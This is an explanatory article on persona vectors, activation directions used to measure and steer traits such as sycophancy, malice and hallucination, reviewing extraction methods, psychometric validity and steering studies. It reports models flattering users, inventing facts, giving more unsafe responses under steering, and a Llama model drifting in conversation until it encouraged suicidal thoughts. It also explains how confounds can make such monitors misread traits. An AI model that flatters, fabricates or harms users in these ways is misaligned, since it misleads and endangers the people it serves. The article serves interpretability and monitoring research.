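# Persona vectors as measures of character traits in language models

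## What persona vectors are and what it takes to measure a trait

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that is associated with a character trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery and agreement), malice, or a tendency to make up facts. Researchers find the direction by having a model write some responses that show the trait and some that do not, then subtracting the average internal activity for the second group from the average for the first. In a new conversation, they can measure how far the model's activity lies along the direction and treat the result as a reading of the trait. They can also push the activity along the direction and see how the model's behaviour changes.

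Anthropic introduced the term in August 2025 in an announcement titled *Persona vectors*. Other researchers soon began treating the vectors as measuring instruments. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which describes an interface for anticipating how a personalized chatbot will behave, concludes that its vectors give "sufficiently accurate trait measurements" for its purposes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) turns the extraction method into a "diagnostic instrument" and applies it to 53 traits. Many of the standards for judging whether such descriptions are justified date from the 1950s, when psychologists developed them for tests of people.

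### Activations, directions and projections

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer updates the list by adding to the numbers in it. This running list is called the residual stream, and its values at one layer for one token are called an activation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an activation as a point in a space with many dimensions, where certain directions correspond to features of the text. How far the point lies along one of these directions shows how prominent that feature is at that layer.

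Suppose activations held two numbers instead of thousands. At some layer, a model's sycophantic responses average (5, 6) and its ordinary responses average (2, 2). The persona vector for sycophancy is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Projecting a new activation onto the vector means multiplying the matching entries, adding the products and dividing by the vector's length. A new response with an activation of (4, 7) projects to (3 × 4 + 4 × 7) / 5 = 8, and one with an activation of (6, 1) projects to 4.4. The sycophantic average projects to 7.8 and the ordinary average to 2.8, so by this measure the first response looks sycophantic and the second is closer to the ordinary ones.

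A projection keeps only an activation's position along one line. The activations (4, 7) and (8, 4) both give 8, although they are some distance apart. If a chattier tone also moves activations along that line, it will register as sycophancy. The number 8 is meaningful only for this model and this layer, because another model would have different averages and activations of a different typical size.

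### Where the method came from

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than today's language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces persona vectors back to Word2vec, which represented words as vectors so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (October 2023) developed a general approach to finding and using such directions in language models' activations. They gave a model pairs of texts or instructions that differed in one concept, such as honesty, and looked for the direction along which the paired activations differed most. They called this direction a reading vector, scored new text by the position of its activations along it, and added or removed such vectors to control the model.

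A result from Zou and colleagues indicates that a model's activations can hold information that its answers do not show, which is a reason to read them. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model got 29.9% right under standard scoring, which ranks the answer choices by the probability that the model gives them. When they instead picked answers using a truthfulness direction from the same model, between 65.9% and 69.8% were right, depending on the examples used to find the direction.

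Steering was developing at the same time. Turner and colleagues had altered the output of an older model, GPT-2-XL, with the difference between a single pair of prompts, but the technique worked only for some behaviours and depended on the wording. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) instead averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so that subtraction would cancel most of what was unrelated to the behaviour. The seven behaviours included sycophancy and hallucination, meaning the invention of facts. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. On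 the same kind of test for sycophancy, the probability fell slightly from 0.63 in both cases, to 0.60 when the vector was added and 0.56 when it was subtracted.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced an automated version of this method. A user supplies a trait's name and description, and the pipeline writes the contrasting prompts, so in principle it can produce a vector for any trait a user can define. The research focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. It used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most later studies start from the accompanying paper by Chen and colleagues (2025).

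Anthropic proposed three uses for persona vectors. The first is monitoring, because rising projections during a conversation or a training run may indicate that the model is shifting toward the trait. The second is mitigation, which means steering against an unwanted trait after training or, less intuitively, steering toward it during training so that the model does not have to change in that direction to fit the data. The third is data flagging, which means finding the examples that are likely to strengthen a trait before training on them. All three uses depend on the vector tracking the trait it is named after.

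### What a measurement claim requires

Measuring a trait requires more than predicting something. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating needs to report only that correlation and the conditions of the study. If the tester also claims that the test measures "anxiety proneness", rival explanations become relevant. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case the correlation should be different when students hear of a threat to their finances. Similarly, a projection onto a persona vector can be useful just because it predicts ratings of sycophancy in one set of conversations, but calling it a measurement of sycophancy requires considering rival explanations.

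If a persona vector is a reliable measure, running the extraction pipeline again with freshly written prompts and new responses should produce nearly the same direction and rank responses in nearly the same order. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a stable estimate should survive changes such as paraphrased prompts, random variation between runs and the passage of time. Researchers commonly compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Psychologists use the same formula to compare the structure of questionnaires, but high values can arise by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that random structures could exceed 0.85 on some questionnaires. A high similarity between two sycophancy vectors should therefore be compared with a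 baseline, such as their similarity to vectors for unrelated traits from the same model.

Criterion validity is a measure's agreement with the behaviour it should indicate. For persona vectors, the usual criterion is a trait score. A second language model, acting as a judge, reads a response and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly it shows the trait. The score is harder to predict from a projection taken at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, than from one taken over the finished response, because the judge rates the same words that produced the finished response's activations.

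The judge can be wrong, too. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the first criterion for temperature was touch. People came to trust the mercury thermometer because it agreed with touch, but it turned out to be the better standard. Observers agreed on its readings, a material's measured melting point hardly varied, and the kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. A persona vector could in principle become a better measure than its judge in the same way. Agreement with the judge can't show this, so it would take outside evidence, such as human ratings or what models do in practical tasks.

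A measure also needs discriminant validity, which means it should not respond to things it isn't meant to measure. A thermometer that also rose with humidity would be a poor one, even if it tracked temperature well in dry rooms. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) showed that psychological tests often lacked discriminant validity. In one set of data from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated their peers on courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with the rated children's courtesy scores on a word-association test. The ratings evidently reflected the method, or a general impression of each child, far more than courtesy.

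Persona vectors can have the same problem because one pipeline typically produces all of them, with similar instructions and the same judge. *Machine Psychometrics* says that a sycophancy test should not merely measure politeness. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) raises the related doubt that a direction may encode only the form of output through which a model expresses a trait, and miss the pattern of behaviour behind it. A useful test has to measure several traits, each in more than one way.

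A direction could reliably indicate sycophancy without contributing to it, just as a thermometer indicates a room's temperature without heating the room. Researchers still have good reason to ask for causal evidence. Changing the direction can mitigate the trait only if the direction affects it, and a direction that only correlates with the trait may stop tracking it once training changes the model. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment: correlating a direction with a behaviour, stimulating or suppressing the direction, removing it to see whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it after complete removal to see whether it is sufficient for the behaviour.

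A direction associated with a trait can score significantly better than chance on a measure of quality without influencing the model's behaviour. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers removed directions associated with capitulation, in which a model gives up its answer, from three models. Removing a direction with a quality score of 0.632, significantly better than chance, had no effect. Nor did removing one at 0.710, just above the paper's bar for a usable direction. Removing one at 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper cautions that three models are too few to set a threshold. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) notes that even an intervention that works does not by itself identify the concept responsible. For example, pushing a model along a "sycophancy"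 direction might increase flattery by making the model more cheerful.

Lastly, a measurement should mean the same thing wherever it is taken, as twenty degrees does in a kitchen and a greenhouse. Psychologists call this measurement invariance when an instrument measures the same thing in two groups, such as speakers of two languages. For persona vectors, the groups may be two models, two stages of training, or two kinds of conversation. Dividing by the typical size of a model's activations puts the numbers on a similar scale, but it does not establish that equal numbers mean equal amounts of sycophancy.

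### States and traits

A projection is computed from particular tokens in a particular conversation, so it most directly measures a state, such as sycophancy in one response. A trait is a tendency of the model, such as a tendency to be sycophantic. Latent State-Trait theory, a framework from personality research, models each observation as the sum of a stable trait, a momentary state and measurement error. The trait's share is its variance divided by the total variance of all three.

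The trait's share of the variance can be small in people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological dimensions, using three posts per user from different forums. Between 72% and 74% of the variance was between posts by the same person. This calculation does not separate states from measurement error, and the study's two scoring methods barely agreed on any single dimension (the average correlation was 0.06), so much of the apparent change between posts may be noise. The study does not estimate the trait's share in language models.

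In Whole Trait Theory, which *Personas Are Not People* (2026) adopts, a trait is a distribution of states around a stable level, so an estimate of a trait should include the spread as well as the average. Suppose that three conversations give projections onto a flattery vector of 2, 2 and 8 in one model and 4, 4 and 4 in another. The averages are equal, but only the first model sometimes flatters heavily. The estimate also has to specify the conversations, since requests for feedback on bad poems would give a different average from coding questions.

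A model's state can change a lot during a conversation while its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress. Over successive turns, the model's activations drifted away from those typical of its default assistant character, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so it can shift the whole distribution of states.

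Researchers use the terms "persona" and "trait" loosely. Beckmann and Butlin reserve "persona" for a stable, recognizable profile of beliefs, values and traits, and doubt that every role a model can play amounts to one. By that definition, a persona vector represents a single trait, not a persona. Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 275 roles, such as "ghost" and "consultant", and for 240 traits. They call both persona vectors, although their role vectors are average activations during role-play, not differences between activations when the model shows a trait and when it suppresses it. Researchers also count hallucination as a trait, though in a person it would be more an error than a part of character. Calling something a trait need not imply anything about minds. For Cronbach and Meehl, attributing a trait to someone means saying that the person will act in a given way in a given situation,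 with some stated probability, and a language model can satisfy that description.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether projections measure traits in this sense, and each can answer a different question.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Repeated extraction with new prompts and responses | Does the procedure find a stable direction? |
| Steering along the direction | Does moving the activations change the behaviour? |
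| Projections against trait scores across prompts and datasets | Does a higher reading go with more of the behaviour in that response? |
| Projections against scores for other traits | Does the direction respond to its own trait or to several at once? |
| Projections before and after fine-tuning | Does a lasting change in the reading go with a lasting change in the model? |
| Projections of training data | Can a reading taken before training forecast that change? |
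| Readings from several models or training stages | Does the same number stand for the same amount of the trait? |

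## How a persona vector is extracted

The extraction pipeline takes a description of a trait and produces a vector for each layer of a target model. Researchers usually choose one of these vectors. One language model writes the prompts, the target model answers them, and a third model judges the answers.

### From a description to a vector

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) described altruistic responses as those that put other people's benefit first, often to the speaker's disadvantage and without expecting anything in return. A capable model uses a description like this to write contrastive system prompts, usually five pairs. System prompts are the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait, and the other calls for its absence or opposite. In one pair for empathy in *Neural Transparency*, the positive prompt calls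 for active listening and compassion, and the negative prompt calls for detachment and a focus on facts alone.

The same model writes questions whose answers could reveal the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. It may also write the judge's rubric. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 40 questions per trait, used half to extract the vector and kept the other half for testing.

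The target model then answers each question under each prompt. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the original pipeline as using five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which gives 200 responses per trait. Lu and colleagues sampled 2,400 responses for each side of each trait.

A model told to show a trait does not always show it, so the judge scores each response for the trait. *Neural Transparency* kept responses to positive prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to negative prompts only if they scored below 50. Some studies also have the judge rate coherence, and they discard garbled responses.

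For each remaining response, the pipeline records the activations at every layer and averages them over the response's tokens. A response of 300 tokens therefore yields one list of numbers per layer. At a given layer, let a⁺₁ to a⁺ₙ be the lists for the n responses that show the trait and a⁻₁ to a⁻ₘ the lists for the m responses that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

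v = (a⁺₁ + … + a⁺ₙ) / n − (a⁻₁ + … + a⁻ₘ) / m

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* uses the same formula for its 53 traits. To take a reading from a new activation a, researchers project it onto v:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

This is the same calculation as in the earlier two-number example, with a · v for the sum of the products and ‖v‖ for the vector's length. Sun and Zhang leave out the division, so their scores also grow with the vector's length. That makes no difference when they compare responses on one vector, but it would distort a comparison between scores on different vectors, such as those for altruism and forgiveness. *Neural Transparency* found that the scale of the scores still varied greatly between traits after dividing by the length, so it also divided each trait's scores by the most extreme ones it could produce with prompts written to elicit them. A score of 0.5 then means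 half the highest score found for that trait, which may not represent the same amount of behaviour as 0.5 on another trait.

### What enters the difference

Suppose that activations hold three numbers. At some layer, the responses that show a trait average (3, 1, 2) and the others average (1, 1, 0). The persona vector is

v = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2)

and its length is √(2² + 0² + 2²) = 2√2. A new response with an activation of (2, 5, 1) projects to

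s = (2 × 2 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 2) / 2√2 = 3/√2 ≈ 2.12.

The trait average projects to 3.54 and the other average to 0.71, so the new response falls halfway between them. The response's second number, 5, is far from anything in either average, but it doesn't affect the projection because both averages have the same second number.

Subtraction removes what the two groups have in common on average and keeps their average differences, including those unrelated to the trait. Suppose the trait is sycophancy, the first number tracks sycophancy, and the third tracks response length. The sycophantic responses happened to be longer, so v gives length as much weight as sycophancy. A long response with no sycophancy, at (1, 1, 2), and a short, sycophantic one, at (3, 1, 0), both project to 2.12. If the two groups had been equally long, v would have been (2, 0, 0), and these responses would have projected to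 1 and 3.

If sycophantic responses are always longer than non-sycophantic ones, v will include length. Tone, vocabulary and formatting can enter a vector in the same way. Sampling more responses does not remove these systematic differences, because averaging cancels only accidental ones.

The less closely the contrasting prompts match, the more unrelated differences the vector captures. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a formality vector from pairs such as a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and a request for a text to a friend about the quarter. The email and the text will differ in audience, medium and probably length, as well as formality. The persona pipeline is stricter because it asks the same questions under both prompts, which removes most differences in topic but not the differences in manner that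 come with the instructions. The empathy prompts above contrast compassion with a focus on facts, so the resulting vector may partly track how factual a response is.

### Who writes the prompts, and how they word the trait

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Anthropic describes it as insincere flattery. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) define it as agreeing with the user whether or not the user is correct. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) contrast it with candour, and in one positive prompt they tell the model to agree even at the expense of factual accuracy. In their prompt for hallucination, they tell the model to invent a plausible answer when it doesn't know one. Following either prompt can lead the model to state falsehoods, so the sycophancy and hallucination vectors could point in similar directions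 even if the model's tendencies to flatter and to make things up are unrelated.

The negative prompt matters just as much, because it determines what the trait is contrasted with. Sun and Zhang contrasted altruism with self-interest, and forgiveness with accountability and caution. They then had Qwen2.5-7B play six economic games, such as dividing $100 with another player. Without instructions, its responses had about the same altruism ratings and projections as under the self-interested prompts. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default in these games. Alternatively, the vector may capture altruism while selfishness lies along some other direction. In that case, a low projection would indicate an absence of altruism but would not distinguish an indifferent response from a selfish one.

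The wording of the prompts also determines whose trait the vector represents. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts one vector from prompts in which the model has the trait and another from prompts in which the user has it. Sun and Zhang similarly distinguished the model's own altruism from the altruism it expects from others, and found that the two vectors were partly distinct.

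Feng and colleagues tested how much it matters which model writes the contrastive prompts. They had four models write prompts, used each set to extract vectors from Llama 3 8B, and steered Llama with those vectors. They measured the effect with PersonalityBench, which rates how strongly responses express each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and the benchmark adds the ratings for opposite ends, so the maximum is 10.

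| Model that wrote the prompts | Mean PersonalityBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Even the smallest writer's prompts did better than instructing Llama to adopt the trait, which scored 8.39, so the method evidently doesn't need a frontier model to write its prompts. But the test measures steering, and vectors that point in quite different directions can all steer a model toward the same trait. The test therefore doesn't show whether the four sets of vectors would rank the same responses in the same order, as they would need to do to be a reliable measure.

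*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares directions more directly. For each of 388 traits, the study took the five characters rated highest and the five rated lowest, and had a model respond as each of them. Each direction was the average activation for a high-rated character minus that for a low-rated one, which gave up to five directions per trait. The median similarity was 0.595 between directions for the same trait and 0.003 between directions for different traits. This is good evidence that the method finds something specific to the trait.

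A similarity of 0.595 is an angle of more than 50 degrees, so a single pair of characters gives only a rough estimate of the direction. Averaging the directions from several pairs improves the estimate if the differences between pairs are mostly random. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions, gives a similarity of about 0.88 between two averages of five such directions. This figure is too optimistic if all the pairs share a bias, such as heroes who talk more than villains.

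### Which tokens to average

The usual vector comes from an average over the response, so it reflects what the model wrote, including its style. The main alternative is to use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracted vectors at the last prompt token, at the first response token and over the whole response. Its experiments used the vectors from the last prompt token to capture the model's state before generation.

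*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) also uses a final token, but takes it from prompts such as "You are an outgoing, energetic individual" and compares them with prompts that describe a reserved person. This takes less computation because it requires no sampled responses. However, the two groups differ only in their prompts, since the model has not yet generated a response. The vector could therefore represent having received an instruction to be outgoing, which the model might not follow. Averaging over responses reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the instruction is still in the model's context while it generates them.

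Researchers often extract a vector from one kind of token and take readings from another. Wu and Henriksson computed vectors from the prompt average, the response average and the last prompt token, and used the response-average vector for steering. According to Lambert, monitoring uses readings from the last prompt token because the aim is to predict a response before the model generates it. A scale based on one kind of token may not apply to another. In the three-number example, 2.12 was halfway between the averages for whole responses, but activations at the end of a prompt have their own averages, so 2.12 could be high or low there.

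*Neural Transparency* takes its readings from the last token of a system prompt. It found that shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with equivalent content, and that scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. A user who shortened a prompt without changing its meaning could therefore see the predicted trait change. The paper attributes the effect of length to noise from averaging over more tokens, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with a reading from a single token.

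### Which layer to use

The standard rule is to choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. According to Izawa and colleagues, the original search tried every fourth layer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the selected layer was 20 for every trait except hallucination, where it was 16. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16 for all traits.

Feng and colleagues repeated the exercise for ten traits in the same 28-layer Qwen model. They added each vector at five layers with the same multiplier and had a judge score the responses.

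| Layer | Mean trait score, ten traits | Score for "careless" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 |

A researcher who chose layer 15 might have concluded that this model has no usable direction for carelessness. Izawa and colleagues offer a partial explanation, having compared persona vectors from different layers of Qwen and found that the direction changes gradually at first, sharply at layer 20, and hardly at all after that. In Llama the sharp change comes at layer 14. Vectors from before and after the change point in different directions, so projections onto them may disagree.

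The direction has already settled by layer 25, so the weak result there needs another explanation. Steering so near the end may leave few layers in which to affect the output. If so, the best layer for steering may not be the best layer for measuring, because measuring doesn't depend on later layers.

*Neural Transparency* instead chose the layer where projections best tracked the requested strength of a trait, averaged across all eight traits. A language model wrote 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five levels of strength, and the study compared these levels with the projections at every layer. At the chosen layer, the level and the projection shared 73% to 90% of their variance for five traits, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination. These percentages are probably slightly too high because the study used the same prompts to choose the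 layer and to calculate the percentages, but using one layer for all eight traits limits that effect.

Wu and Henriksson used a layer near the middle of each model instead of searching for the best one. A fixed rule avoids selecting a layer that looks good only by chance, but it can miss the best layer. In Qwen2.5-7B the middle is layer 14, well before the sharp change that Izawa and colleagues found.

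### Filtering and refusals

The filter determines which responses are averaged to define the trait. With a threshold of 50, a response that scores 51 for sycophancy counts as much as one that scores 99. Lu and colleagues added a stricter test, keeping a trait only if at least ten of its prompt pairs produced scores 50 or more points apart. Researchers have paid more attention to the choice of layer than to the threshold, which they usually leave at 50.

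Filtering responses singly rather than in pairs can also distort the vector. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one scored below 50, so both groups covered the same questions. *Neural Transparency* filtered the two groups separately, which keeps more data but can leave the groups covering different questions. For example, a model might follow an "evil" prompt when the question is about office rivalry but refuse when it is about violence. The evil group would then contain only responses about office rivalry, while the harmless group would contain responses about both topics. The vector would point partly away from violence, so a violent topic would lower the reading for evil.

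If the model refuses every time it is prompted to be evil, no vector can be extracted. The judge gives each refusal a low trait score and the filter discards it, so n is zero in the formula and the first average is undefined. Turning off the filter would produce a vector, but both groups would consist of harmless responses, so the vector would mostly capture the difference between refusing and answering, not evil.

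Moskvoretskii and colleagues encountered this limit while extracting vectors from partly trained versions of a model. The earliest versions could not write coherent text, and some later ones wrote coherently but did not express the requested trait. They tracked the share of responses that passed the filter and treated a sufficient share as a precondition for extraction. This share does not measure the vector's strength, since vectors from versions with low pass rates could steer as strongly as those from later versions. But a low pass rate leaves fewer responses to average, so the random error in the average would be about five times as large with 4 usable responses as with 100.

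*Neural Transparency* suggests that refusals may have made its vectors for safety-relevant traits less accurate. This is a problem for monitoring, because developers train models hardest against the traits they most want to detect. The more often a model refuses to act maliciously on request, the fewer malicious responses there are from which to extract a malice vector. A failed extraction also doesn't show that the model lacks the trait, since it might still emerge under a cleverer prompt or after fine-tuning.

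### The judge as a yardstick

The judge model can affect the process at three points. It selects the responses that define the vector, scores the steering tests that determine the layer, and supplies the trait scores that researchers use to check the projections. Feng and colleagues, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, and Sun and Zhang all use OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini for both selection and scoring. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that this may be circular.

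Suppose the judge mistakes a warm tone for altruism. The filter will keep warm responses in the altruistic group and cold ones in the other, so the vector will include warmth. A new response that is warm but selfish will then have a high projection onto the vector and get a high score from the judge, and this agreement will look like evidence of criterion validity.

Feng and colleagues test the vector on new questions, which ensures that it isn't tied to the original ones but doesn't remove the judge's bias. Izawa and colleagues also use new questions, but with the same ten system prompts that produced the vector. When one model writes both the prompts and the judge's rubric, the same mistake about the trait can affect both.

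As one check, Feng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the same steered responses as GPT-4.1-mini. Under the strongest steering toward inventiveness, the three gave average scores of 95.5, 96.8 and 96.1. This close agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on a quirk of one company's model. But averages can match even if the judges disagree about individual responses, and models trained on similar text may share the same biases.

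Human ratings are a better check, and the results so far are mixed. Feng and colleagues asked three experts to rate 200 responses on a five-point scale without knowing how strongly the model had been steered. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts' mean rating, and Claude's did equally well. However, the responses ranged from steered against a trait to strongly steered toward it, and raters agree more easily on the order of items that differ a lot. The correlation would probably be lower for ordinary, unsteered responses alone.

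*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports a larger gap. Two people rated 120 responses for four personas, using the same rubric as GPT-4.1-mini. They agreed with each other 94.8% of the time but with the model only 78.55% of the time on average. The paper cites these results as support for using the model as a judge. The lower agreement with the model also means that it isn't interchangeable with a third human rater, and that some of the disagreement between projections and trait scores may come from the scores.

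Human raters who see only the text can share the judge's weakness. Sun and Zhang could also measure the model's decisions in games, which did not depend on anyone's impression. In one game, the model had previously cost another player $100 and could offer compensation. Strong steering toward altruism tripled the judge's altruism ratings but raised the amount offered by only 50%. In a game about trusting a partner with money, steering toward forgiveness made the model's choices less forgiving, even though the judge's forgiveness ratings rose. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30.

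A vector that matched the judge's ratings in that game would have measured forgiving language. Comparing projections with the amounts sent would reveal this, but few traits can be checked against such a direct count of what the model did.

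## What steering experiments show about the directions

Steering tests whether a direction influences a trait. While the model writes a response, researchers add a multiple of the persona vector to its activations at one layer. If a is the original activation, v the vector and α the steering strength, the layers above receive

a′ = a + αv

In the earlier two-number example, the sycophancy vector was (3, 4) and ordinary responses averaged (2, 2). Steering with α = 1 moves that average to (5, 6), the average for sycophantic responses. If the model then begins to flatter users, adding the vector caused the change, because the prompt and the weights stayed the same.

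Even if adding a vector raises the score for a trait, the vector may not be specific to that trait. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may make things up, so a random vector might also raise hallucination scores. Researchers can check this by steering with random vectors of the same length, or with vectors computed after shuffling the labels that mark which responses show the trait. They can also subtract the vector, which should weaken the trait, and vary the steering strength α to see whether a stronger push has a larger effect.

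### The first demonstrations and their cost

Anthropic used steering to validate its vectors. When the evil vector was added, the model began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. Anthropic concluded that the vectors are causally related to the character a model expresses. General disruption is an unlikely explanation because each vector produced a different behaviour that matched its label.

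Anthropic also tried using steering to undo the effects of fine-tuning. It fine-tuned models on data that made them more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, then subtracted the matching vector as the models generated text. This weakened the traits, but in some cases it also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. (Steering during training lowered scores little or not at all.) Steering that affected only sycophancy would not make a model worse at exam questions, so at the strengths that lowered scores, the steering must have affected something else as well.

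Feng and colleagues report that steering barely changed accuracy on MMLU, which went from 0.71 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and stayed at 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, their system set the steering strength automatically for each prompt, and the values on MMLU were near zero. When they fixed the strength at 1, they found side effects. Unsteered Qwen gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Steering it toward inventiveness raised the rate to 29.8%, and steering it toward consistency, the opposite pole, lowered it to 20.5%.

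### Fifty-three traits in two models

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* steered two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with vectors for 53 traits, a much wider range. These cover the conduct of clinicians, the manner of elementary-school teachers, generic traits such as sarcasm, and "agentic" traits, such as resourcefulness, that matter when a model carries out tasks. The study tried steering strengths from 0 to 2.5 at several layers, and gpt-oss-20b scored the responses from 0 to 100.

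The study then sorted the traits by baseline and gain. The baseline is the average trait score without steering, and the gain is the rise in that score at steering strength 2.5, averaged over the layers. A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10. It is steerable if its baseline is below 70, its gain is at least 10, and its scores trend upward at one or more layers. It is intractable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at most 10, or if the procedure yields no usable vector.

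| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out the evil trait, which the model refused to express. Researchers can sometimes find a working direction for a refused trait, so "intractable" may mean that the standard procedure failed.

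Exaggerated and undesirable styles responded most to steering. Hyperbole had the largest gain in both models, 42.3 points in Qwen and 45.5 in gpt-oss-20b. The next largest gains were in impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol and hallucination for Qwen, and in playfulness, excessive validation and sycophancy for gpt-oss-20b.

The study concludes that training sets a model's defaults and that steering mainly brings out departures from them. The cutoffs partly build in this result, because a trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points and so counts as natural however strong its vector is. Subtracting the vector would be a better test, but the study did not do this systematically. When Feng and colleagues subtracted the calmness vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the calmness score fell from 96.1 to 54.8, even though adding the vector had almost no effect. Many of the 24 natural traits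 in Qwen3-8B might respond the same way.

The natural class also includes the humour vector for gpt-oss-20b, even though adding it lowered the model's humour scores by 27.4 points on average. Strong steering may have spoiled the jokes, or the vector may represent something other than humour. The class labels are therefore best treated as rough groupings. Moving the baseline cutoff by 5 points in either direction changed no labels, but moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed as many as ten per model.

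A board-certified psychologist, who did not know the steering results, marked 7 of the 17 clinician traits as desirable and 10 as undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models. The exception was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural, so the study reports that the psychologist's ratings matched the steering results on 16 of 17 traits.

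The match suggests that training has given the models clinical manners that one expert considers broadly good. It is weak evidence about the vectors, because it depends on how the models behave without steering. A quick screen that used only baseline scores and refusals agreed with the full steering results on 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b.

Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b scored its own responses. As a check, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini both scored the same steered responses from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The two judges' scores followed similar curves as the steering strength increased. This supports using gpt-oss-20b to judge other models, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward its own responses.

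A more serious gap, acknowledged in the paper, is the lack of controls that steer with random vectors of matching length or with vectors from shuffled labels. Moskvoretskii and colleagues included both controls in their study of pretraining. Without them, general disruption of the model could account for some of the 38.6-point gain for hallucination in Qwen. Disruption is a less plausible explanation for the similar gain in rigid adherence to protocol, because expressing that trait requires somewhat orderly output.

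### Steering with two vectors at once

If each vector controlled its own trait independently, adding two vectors should produce both traits. The same study tested this in Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 generic traits, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5. It compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone.

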